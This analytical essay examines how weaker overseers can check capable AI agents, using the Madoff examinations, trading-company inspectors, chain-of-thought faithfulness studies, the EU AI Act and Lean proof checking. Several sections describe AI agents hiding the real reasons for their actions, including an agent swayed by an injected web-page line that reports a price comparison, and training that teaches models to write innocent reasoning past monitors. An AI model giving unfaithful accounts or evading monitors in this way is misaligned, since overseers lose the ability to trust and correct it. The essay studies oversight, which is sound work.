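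*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, describes two broad ways for a novice to decide whom to believe. He can try to settle the question himself, or he can assess the reliability of the people answering it. The paper calls the first approach "extremely unpromising", because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Yet a director took that approach when he read the papers and decided whether an official had acted well. Such review suits an overseer who is roughly the agent's equal.

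### The Madoff examinations

In December 2008, the American stockbroker Bernard Madoff confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. By then, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates such firms in the US, had carried out two investigations and three examinations connected with his investment business. The SEC's Inspector General, H. David Kotz, told a Senate committee how these inquiries had missed the fraud (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009).

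The SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. One of them, sent in 2005 and titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about thirty warning signs and described a Ponzi scheme as highly likely. According to the complaint, Madoff's returns were impossibly steady and he claimed to trade an unrealistic volume of options. Private firms considering an investment noticed much the same signs, and many decided not to invest even though they had no power to demand documents.

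The examiners did lack one crucial fact: whether Madoff had made the trades at all. Outside bodies could have told them. In 1992 the SEC sought the Depository Trust Company's records of his firm's share positions, but it accepted copies from Madoff instead of getting them directly from the company. In a later examination, examiners drafted a letter asking the brokers' own regulatory association for trading data, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review.

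The SEC lacked more than information about Madoff, since its staff twice got answers to their questions and did not act on them. In the other examination, an SEC assistant director wrote to a financial institution that, according to Madoff, cleared his trades. The institution replied that his account had shown no activity in the period. The assistant director saw no need to follow this up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply. During the investigation that followed the 2005 complaint, staff asked whether Madoff had held any options on a particular date, learned that he had held none, and took no further steps.

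The follow-up report, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), found that the examination teams lacked the necessary expertise. The Washington team looked only for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from them) because that was what its group knew about, although the complaint had raised other serious matters. The examiners also did not understand how Madoff's firm carried out and settled its trades. The SEC had specialists in investment advisers who would have known to verify the returns and check who held the assets, but neither team asked them for help.

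General ability was no substitute for this knowledge. The Washington Times (2009) quoted the judgement that being "a smart person who is a generalist is insufficient", and that the examiners lacked the skills to match Madoff. A director from the City of London who had to tax Bengal was in a similar position.

Lack of time seems to have mattered less, although the examiners gave it as their reason for not sending the letter. They would not have had to read much. The Inspector General's consultants later compared one fund's statements with official trading records for a few days in March 2005. They concluded that the same comparison, with some further inquiry, would probably have exposed the scheme, or at least the fictitious trades.

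Some of the failure does not fit any of the three gaps. Kotz found that examiners repeatedly caught Madoff in contradictions and then accepted implausible answers. One team believed it might face legal liability if it contacted the funds that invested with him. Two offices ran almost identical examinations without knowing it until Madoff told one team about the other. Kotz found no evidence that senior officials had interfered or that personal connections had influenced the work. An examiner who notices a contradiction has the facts and at least some skill, but also needs the confidence and support to pursue it.

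That confidence partly depends on knowledge. Talking Points Memo reported that Madoff used his air of authority to confuse and intimidate the examiners. He once gave the SEC his clearing account number and expected a single call to expose him, but nobody followed up. Someone who knew how trades settle would have been harder to impress and would have known what the number was for.

The Inspector General wrote after the confession, when it was obvious which complaints had been right. The SEC must also have received detailed complaints about honest firms, and neither document shows how an examiner at the time could have told those from the correct ones. The private firms' conclusions are better evidence than hindsight because the firms reached them while the scheme was still running.

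Many of the follow-up report's 37 recommendations were about competence. Managers were to choose examiners for their expertise and not just their availability, and half of the examination staff were to gain a professional certificate within three years. Examiners were also always to verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party. This would probably have caught Madoff even if the examiners had never understood his strategy.

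A poor examination could also be worse than none. When investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had already examined his business, and Kotz found that this reassured some of them. The SEC's failure to find fraud did harm because other people took it as a sign that Madoff was honest. The arithmetic above, in which an overseer who guesses neither gains nor loses anything, leaves out this harm.

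### Is it mainly a matter of time?

Some researchers think that overseers of AI will be limited less by their competence than by the number of actions they have to check. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker overseers, human or AI, reliably supervise stronger AI systems. People often justify these methods by imagining an AI whose actions nobody could understand. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that a more typical case will be an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which a person could understand after spending a lot of time on it.

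An overseer in that position can spend only a little human labour on each action, because there are so many, and anything too subtle to catch with that much labour will get through. According to the essay, much of the danger will probably come from early powerful models that are not much smarter than people. On this view, it seems implausible that a harmful action by such a model would escape notice if a company spent its entire AI budget on checking that one action. But no company will do that, and the action may well escape a check that lasts only a few minutes. Checking also causes delay, since an agent may have to sit idle until the check is finished.

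If this is right, researchers should focus on reducing the resources each check requires. The essay suggests measuring how the quality of oversight changes with the resources people put into it, for instance when they search code for deliberately planted weaknesses. It also raises the possibility of training models on far fewer human judgements, each much more careful and expensive than today's.

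The Company's history gives the argument some support. The directors' competence gap was partly a shortage of time, because they could have closed it with some years of study, as Mill did. But while twenty extra clerks can clear a backlog of letters in a few months, hiring more clerks who don't know Bengal can't make up for the lack of someone who does.

The essay concedes that some actions could be too subtle to understand on any budget, and the comments beneath it discuss what understanding an action means. A reader asked what it would mean to understand a single left turn by an AI solving a maze, apart from its plan for the whole maze. The reply was that a person could check where the AI ends up, because nobody minds which turns it takes. For a change to a company's software, the reviewer would need to understand the relevant code, the tests and the purpose of the change. She would need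 to know how good the change was, but not what the best possible solution would be.

An obfuscated argument is a long chain of plausible steps with a flaw that nobody can find. Suppose a reader checks a hundred steps and has a 99% chance of being right about each. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all hundred steps are sound is only about 37%. The reader has understood every step and has good reason to accept each one, but the conclusion is still more likely than not to rest on a mistake. More time would help only if it made the reader considerably more accurate on each step or revealed a shorter argument.

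This answers the claim that a person who can understand any single step can also judge the whole. It does not show that agents already produce arguments no person could judge, and the essay's forecast about early models is no better established. In practice, an overseer with a fixed deadline fails in the same way whether the essay is right or the arguments are beyond every reader, but paying for more readers is a good investment only in the first case.

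*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single measure that covers both problems in companies that use AI to do the research behind new AI systems. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight this work needs and how much it gets. An organisation's oversight capacity, meaning how much oversight it could achieve, includes both the expertise to understand the research and the labour and tools to check it.

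Automation could narrow or widen this gap. It could free researchers from routine work and give them more time to check results. AI systems also leave far more detailed logs than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not tolerate. But AI systems also produce more work to check, and some of it may use mathematics that the staff do not know. Researchers who stop writing code themselves may gradually lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes in it.

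Chan and colleagues also note that an organisation can have the capacity for oversight and not use it, because of the cost or through negligence. That covers the part of the Madoff case that a lack of facts, skill or time does not explain. A single measure of the oversight gap does not show which remedy to try, so a company could see the gap widen and hire fifty more reviewers when it needed two who understood the mathematics. The paper does propose separate measurements that would help, including how researchers spend their time and retrospective studies of how well oversight worked.

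### Where AI agents stand against skilled people

An overseer's competence gap depends on how good the agent is at the particular task. The most detailed measurements of this ability are for software. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that models were rapidly improving at the skills used in AI research and becoming harder to measure. METR measures ability by a "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

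In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 publicly available models reached as much as 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR estimated that the time horizon was then doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually did at least as well as the skilled people it tested.

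These figures are less exact than they look. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. A time horizon is also the task length at which a model still fails half of the tasks. Even so, a figure of roughly 27 hours means that an agent can hand over work that would have taken a skilled programmer more than three working days. A manager with half an hour to review it has a volume gap, and one who could not have written the program however long they had has a competence gap as well.

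Agents do much worse at some other work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about twice the score of its own Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

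The increase in a year is very large, but the best of these agents still fell short of the professional on well over half of the projects. A client who knows the trade would often be more skilled than the agent and could review its work much as a director reviewed a purchase of cloth. The same client might be unable to follow a large program written by the agent. Both tests also rely on work that somebody can check or compare, so we can learn little from them about how agents perform when no available judge is skilled enough to assess the answer.

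## Logs: when a complete record is not an understandable one

People who ask for a complete log of an AI agent's work usually also want it to be faithful, legible and short enough for its reader to finish. A record is complete if it leaves out nothing the agent did, and faithful if the reasons in it are the agent's real reasons. It is legible if a given reader can correctly work out from it what the agent did and why. Mill praised the Company's records mainly because they were complete, but a complete record can lack any of the other three qualities.

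The letters that piled up in the London office were complete, and the clerks could understand any one of them, but there were too many to read. An AI agent's closing message is short and clear, but it may leave out the two tests that failed. A Bengal village accountant's papers might give the true reason for every charge, yet a Company official might not understand them at all.

A record can also be complete and easy to understand but unfaithful, meaning that it misstates why the agent acted. Suppose an agent has to book a hotel for a business trip, and a web page it opens contains a line recommending a particular hotel. The agent books that hotel because of the line, but writes that it chose the hotel by comparing prices. The log is complete, since it includes the page with the recommendation, and it is short and easy to follow, but the reason the agent wrote in it is false.

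Whether a log is legible or too long depends on the reader, unlike its completeness and faithfulness. An engineer can make a log complete without knowing who will read it, but to make it legible, somebody has to rewrite it for the reader or teach the reader to understand it.

### Chess and Go

The record of a chess or Go game can be complete and accurate but still hard to understand. A chess record is a list of moves that fits on one sheet, and anyone can replay it. Neither game has hidden information, so a spectator can see everything about the position that the players can. Yet strong players may not understand why a program's move is good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised both the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with move 37 of its second game against Lee.

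AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could advance and attack it, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Anyone reading the moves would see the bishop take two turns to reach a square it could have reached in one.

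The reason was that the pawn's move leaves Black's king vulnerable. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, who describe this position, tried to teach such ideas to people. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the numbers inside its network along the line it preferred with the numbers along inferior lines. They then looked for a set of weights v, mostly zeros, that gave the preferred line the higher score at every step t:

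v · z⁺(t) > v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺ is the list of internal numbers for the preferred line, and z⁻ is the list for an inferior one. The researchers called each such v a concept. Positions where the same inequality holds are examples of that concept and can serve as puzzles.

Fewer than 2% of the concepts passed both of the researchers' tests. The first test was whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an early, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's moves in these positions, trained it on some puzzles and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns in human grandmasters' games accounted for them too well.

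Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried the puzzles. Each first solved a set without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved a new set on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
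| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because results that varied this much between concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice 0.3, so it is probably not due to chance.

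It is less certain that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have started looking for stranger moves after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. A comparison group that studied other strange positions would have helped settle this, but the study had none. Schut and colleagues also struggled to name the concepts, so the grandmasters may have become better at finding the moves without being able to say why the moves work.

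The study is still decent evidence that teaching can help people understand some records they couldn't understand before. But its pupils were among the best players alive, and they knew AlphaZero was worth learning from because anyone can count its wins. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the grandmasters learned to agree with the program more often. An overseer who learned this way from an agent of unknown quality would pick up its mistakes along with its skill, and would then approve those mistakes.

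Some of what such a program learns is familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could find many human chess concepts in the network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues roughly estimated that, at one late layer of the network, AlphaZero's games contained only about 5% more distinct features than human games.

But the part of a program that people recognise may not be the part that makes it strong. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its better play, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

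### Minutes and machine reasoning

Unlike AlphaZero, language models give reasons in words. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. A reader can test this reasoning one inference at a time, as with a council member's minute.

However, a minute reported thinking its author had already done, while a model's chain of thought is partly the thinking itself. The model produces text a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on everything before it, so a figure worked out in one line is available in the next. When a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing, it has to do some of the working in the text. In this respect the chain of thought may be better evidence than a minute, since Sir Robert Grant could have reached his view of the Rajah of Sattara in private and written something else.

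But much of a model's computation never appears as text, and the text that does appear may not serve the purpose for the model that it seems to serve for a reader. It may work more like marks on scratch paper than like an explanation. A model's log also lacks other checks that applied to a minute. Grant signed his, and London could write back and quote his words to him years later. A model can answer questions about its reasoning, but those answers may not be faithful either.

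### Testing whether the reasons are real

Researchers cannot ask a model for its real reasons and compare them with the written ones, so they change something and watch the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four standard tests:

- Make the model answer without reasoning. If the answer is the same, it may not have needed the reasoning.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning. If the model was relying on the text, the answer should change.
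- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the content of the reasoning was unnecessary.

In another common test, researchers slip a hint into the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Position* (2026) describes a more general version, in which researchers change the factor that the reasoning presents as decisive and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For the hotel agent, they would raise the price of the hotel it chose. If the agent still booked that hotel, price was not the real reason.

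Models often fail the hint test. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites 2025 work on reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. The share of used hints that these models disclosed was often 20% or less, and as low as 1%. The paper also cites a 2026 study of twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download), whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier work that found reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones, but that work tested only one kind of hint on one multiple-choice exam.

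These percentages are hard to compare because a judge, usually another AI model, has to decide whether a piece of reasoning admits to using the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that the score depends on that decision. Planted hints are also artificial, so a model that doesn't admit to using one on an exam question might still give the true reason for changing a payroll program. But the tests do show that plausible accounts often leave out what decided the answer.

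Even when none of the reasoning is false, a reader may not be able to tell which part of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, gave mathematics problems to small models from the Qwen3 family and cut each written solution into steps. After every step they made the model continue from that point 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as in the original solution. The importance of a step is the change it makes in that probability:

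A = P(same answer, given the text through this step) − P(same answer, given only the text before it)

In one geometry solution, the model twice flagged a possible error, first in the problem setup and later in the coordinates of one point. The two sentences look equally useful, but the first made no difference, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. The solution ran to more than 300 steps, so a reviewer with ten minutes would have needed to know where to look.

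Du and colleagues then asked other AI models to pick out the important steps by reading the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the data allowed. A model trained for this task did reasonably well on solutions with wrong answers but poorly on those with right answers. If an agent is usually right, most of its logs will be the kind that model handled poorly.

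Du and colleagues also found that, with extended reasoning switched on, the share of solutions in which a right answer was likely from start to finish rose from 24% to 61%. Their stronger claim, that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to write, doesn't quite follow, because each of the 50 continuations contains fresh reasoning. A model might need to do the working every time and get it right every time. For the same reason, a step may have no measured importance because the model would otherwise have replaced it with another just as good.

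The study's largest model had eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), probably far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, and the judges were all AI models. A mathematician might have spotted the important steps more often, but most overseers of AI agents don't have a reader that skilled.

### What training does to the text

Developers usually train reasoning models by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct answers. Nobody grades the reasoning, so it could stop reflecting how the model reaches its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 finding that this training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

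The text may also become harder to read. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training for correct answers alone lowered the legibility of a model's reasoning by 2.1 points, while training for faithfulness alone raised it by 1.5. A method that rewarded both kept an average legibility score of 94.1. These differences are small, and another AI model gave the scores, so a payroll manager might not find high-scoring text clear.

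*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports the opposite effect: training on checkable answers made the written reasoning follow the model's internal computation more closely, even though the training did not reward this. It suggests that the training narrows the model to fewer, more predictable patterns of reasoning. This may partly explain why the studies disagree, since reasoning can become more predictable without becoming more candid. The effect probably also depends on the model, the tasks and the measure. The evidence does not show that training on results always damages the written reasoning, but developers cannot assume that it is harmless.

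*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) takes up the view that readable reasoning is a piece of good luck, and lists several ways in which developers could lose it:

- They may train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, so that it learns to write what the monitor accepts.
- They may let the reasoning leak into the grading by accident.
- They may reward the wrong thing.
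- They may build models that do their intermediate reasoning in internal numbers instead of words.

A developer who grades only a model's final answers may still change its reasoning, because the same model writes both. If models reasoned in numbers instead of words, the log could still list every action, but an overseer would again be like a chess player replaying AlphaZero's games, who can see each move without knowing the reason for it.

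### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act has one article about logs and another about the people who oversee a system, and both apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that repairs a payroll program may well fall outside both groups.

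Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events that help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and watch it in operation. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the logs must also include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

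The article requires a degree of completeness suited to the system's purpose, but it does not require the log to include reasons or to be understandable. Article 14 comes closer to requiring legibility. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, "correctly interpret" its output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override it, and stop it. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must also separately confirm a biometric match, with some exceptions for police and border work.

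So the Act recognises that an overseer needs skill as well as information. But the duty to help overseers interpret the output applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act sets no minimum level of skill. An inspector can check compliance with Article 12 by looking for the entries in a log. Compliance with Article 14 is harder to check, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses that problem. One convincing test would be to give the overseers a set of outputs, some with known errors, and count how many of the errors they catch.

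*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together, the usual logs of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and error messages do not meet even the requirements of Article 12. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible for what, or to an overseer who never used the power to intervene. A log of the agent alone would not show, for example, that a manager had approved its work in four seconds.

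Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, set the current start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also relaxed companies' duty to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

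### Logs that nobody can read at the time

A log that nobody can follow when the agent writes it can still be worth keeping, because later readers may find uses for it, as Joseph Hume did for the Sattara papers. Someone who reads an AI agent's log in 2030 may know more than today's overseer and have better software for searching and summarising it.

A later reader also knows what went wrong. An overseer who reads the log of a payroll repair on the day it is made has to judge whether any of several hundred steps was a mistake. If staff are later found to have received too much holiday pay since March, an investigator can start from the wrong figure, find the line of code that produced it and search the log for whatever changed that line. This requires a complete log with accurate times, but it takes much less skill than judging the whole repair, and it works even if the agent gave false reasons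 for what it did.

An investigator can also rerun an AI agent's decisions, which was impossible with a governor of Bombay. Du and colleagues' method in effect restarts a model from many points in its own record to see where the outcome changes. If a company had kept the exact text, the same version of the model and a copy of the files as they stood, an investigator could find the step at which an agent became likely to delete a customer's data. This would take a lot of computation, since 50 restarts at each of 300 steps makes 15,000 runs. The investigator would also need the model as well as the log, and developers often retire models.

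The log must also still exist when someone needs it. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, says that organisations using high-risk systems under the AI Act must keep their logs for at least six months. Six months would be long enough for an accident that somebody notices quickly, but possibly not for a tax error that comes to light at the end of the year.

Finding the faulty step does not settle who is legally liable for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that technical records can show that an agent existed and had permission to use a system, but not who was legally responsible for it or whether that person had validly given it authority. The paper proposes a public register that ties each agent to a legal person, and warns that without one, courts will be unable to trace the evidence.

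That warning seems too strong for simple cases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, without needing a register. The warning is more plausible when agents from several companies have acted on one another's messages, because each company may hold only part of the record.

The case for logs as a deterrent is weaker. A Company servant who knew his letters would reach London could lose his post over them, perhaps years later. An AI agent has no career to protect, and being logged may not affect what it does. But the people who build and use agents do have something to lose, and a manager who expects a court to read the log may set tighter limits on the agent. The same worry could also lead a company to keep as few records as the law allows.

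During training, developers could penalise the model for whatever a monitor flags in its log. If they penalise the model's written reasoning, it may learn to write innocent reasoning while behaving as before, which would also make the log unreliable for later investigators. Penalising recorded actions is safer because the model cannot reword them. The reasoning may still change, though, because the same model that learns to avoid the penalty also writes the reasoning.

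## Inspection: testing a result without following the work

An overseer who cannot follow an agent's log may still be able to inspect the work, which means testing it or its results directly instead of relying on the agent's account. The trading companies turned to inspection when they no longer trusted the letters from Asia. Fassotte (2022), in *Information Management Across a Dispersed Geography*, traced letters between the Dutch East India Company's post at Surat in western India, its Asian headquarters at Batavia and its directors in Amsterdam from 1647 to 1650. The agents shared information to suit their own interests when they could. More letters would not have helped much, since the same men would have written them.

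In September 1769 the English Company's directors decided to send three men to inspect its operations in India. According to The National Archives' *Papers concerning Henry Vansittart, Luke Scrafton, and Francis Forde*, the directors empowered them to "superintend, direct, control, conduct, manage and transact" all the Company's business there. Vansittart had been governor of Bengal, Scrafton had represented the Company at the court of its Nawab, and Forde had commanded troops there. Their ship, the *Aurora*, disappeared after leaving the Cape of Good Hope in December, so they never reached Bengal, which suffered a famine in 1770. When the directors planned another such commission in 1772, Parliament stopped it.

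The Dutch directors had done better with Hendrik van Reede, whom they appointed in 1684 to look into fraud and private trading at the Cape, in Ceylon and in India. Van Reede had run the Dutch posts on the Malabar coast in the 1670s, and his commission placed him above the local governors. He went from settlement to settlement and took action against officials he thought guilty. He died at sea in December 1691, on his way to inspect Surat.

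These men did not need to know how to do all the work they inspected. Few merchants could weave, but the companies' buyers kept samples of cloth, and an inspector could compare a delivered piece with the sample. He could also count the silver in the treasury, or the soldiers on parade, and check the total against the books. Other frauds took experience to recognise. An inspector had to know the local price of cloth to see that an official had overcharged the Company, and he had to suspect that some of the soldiers on parade might be labourers hired for the morning. Vansittart and Van Reede had both run settlements like those they were to inspect, so they knew most of the frauds, but Vansittart could not have judged the tax due on a field in Bihar by looking at it.

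### Checking a product of two matrices

The sample pieces were useful because comparing two cloths is far easier than weaving one. Many other tasks are also easier to check than to do. A hard sudoku may take an hour to fill in, but checking the finished grid takes a minute. This difference is the best reason to think that a weak overseer can supervise a strong agent, and in some cases mathematicians can say exactly how large it is.

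A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two matrices, A and B, is to match each row of A with each column of B, multiply the corresponding numbers and add up the results. If both matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, the product has a million entries and each takes a thousand multiplications, for a billion in total. Suppose an agent hands over a matrix C and says it is the product. In the late 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test such a claim without redoing the multiplication.

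The checker tosses a coin a thousand times to make a random list r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, which gives a list of a thousand numbers, and multiplies A by that list. Separately, she multiplies C by r. If C is the true product, the two results have to agree:

A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying a grid by a list takes a million multiplications, so the three steps take about three million. For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent's answer, C, has 51 as its last entry. If the coins give r = (1, 1), then A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the checker knows that C is wrong. If they give r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the checker misses the mistake, because the column that contains it is multiplied by zero.

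A wrong C passes a single check at most half the time. If an entry in C is wrong, switching the coin toss for its column while the other tosses stay fixed changes the difference between the two results in that entry's row. The results can therefore agree in that row for heads or for tails, but not for both. The chance that a wrong C passes 20 separate checks is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Twenty checks take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number needed to multiply the matrices.

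An ordinary spot check is much weaker than Freivalds's check. With 60 million multiplications, the checker could instead recalculate 60,000 of the million entries. If just one entry were wrong, she would have a 6% chance of finding it. Freivalds's check does better because every entry in a row contributes to the total for that row, so a mistake anywhere has a good chance of changing a total. An inspector who opened sixty bales of cloth out of a thousand was making the weaker kind of check, because a rotten bale does not change how the others look.

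The test doesn't show how the agent found C, and it works just as well if the agent is a much better mathematician than the checker. The checker must toss the coins after the agent has handed over its answer, because an agent that knew r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C. The checks must also be independent, which is hard to arrange with human readers. A manager who misjudges a log 30% of the time will probably make most of the same mistakes when she reads it again.

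Interactive proofs extend this idea to questions whose answers are too long to write down or inspect. Suppose that an overseer cannot tell red from green, and an agent says that two balls that look identical to her are different colours. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the agent can answer correctly every time. If they don't, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, she can be practically certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff set out the general theory, in which a verifier with limited computing power puts random questions to a prover that has unlimited power and may lie.

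In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that such questioning can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer took. The method turns the original question into a claim about a sum with too many terms for the verifier to add up. In each round the prover gives a short formula that is supposed to account for the current claim. The verifier checks that it does, picks a random number, and makes the prover defend the formula's value at that number in the next round. Two different short formulas agree at only a few numbers, so a prover that starts with a false claim will almost certainly have to defend another false claim in each round, until the claim is simple enough for the verifier to calculate herself and see that it is false.

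Those problems include whether White can force a win from a given chess position, even on a much larger board, provided that the rules set a reasonable limit on the length of a game. So a person who can barely play could, in principle, verify that a move wins. But the prover in Shamir's theorem may have to do an astronomical amount of calculation. AlphaZero only estimates which positions are good, so it could not answer the verifier's questions. Proposals for AI systems to debate each other in front of a weaker judge borrow from this theory and have the same difficulty.

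### Proofs too long for anyone to read

Mathematicians now accept AI-written proofs that nobody has read in full, because the agents write them in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. It accepts a step only if it follows from Lean's axioms or from something the kernel has already accepted.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running one of the company's models rewrote a simplified version of Wiles's proof in Lean over 11 days in August 2026. The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, gave only occasional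 instructions about what to do next. The agents produced 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about fifteen months to read them all.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was already leading a five-year project to put a proof of the theorem into Lean, and Anthropic asked him to look at the code. He opened it in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer, in case the unknown code deleted his files. His machine ran out of memory, so he told Anthropic he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the whole proof run. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Buzzard reported in *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, that the proof passed and that checking it took nearly 20 times as long as checking all of Mathlib.

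In October 2026 the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, a complete set of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. All other finite groups are built from the simple ones, and the theorem lists every simple one. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

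The agents also found mistakes that human reviewers had missed for decades. Most were misprints, errors in tables or forgotten conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe proving the theorem a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The reviewers of the original papers were specialists, so this is strong evidence that a mechanical check can find mistakes that expert reading misses.

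The kernel's check does not depend on who wrote the proof, or on their skill or honesty. A skilled and dishonest agent could hide a false step on page 9,000 from a tired mathematician, but the kernel checks that page the same way as the first.

### What people still have to read

The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem is the one that people wanted. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard writes Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of Lean that look correct but let a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement and rejects only attempts to prove it.

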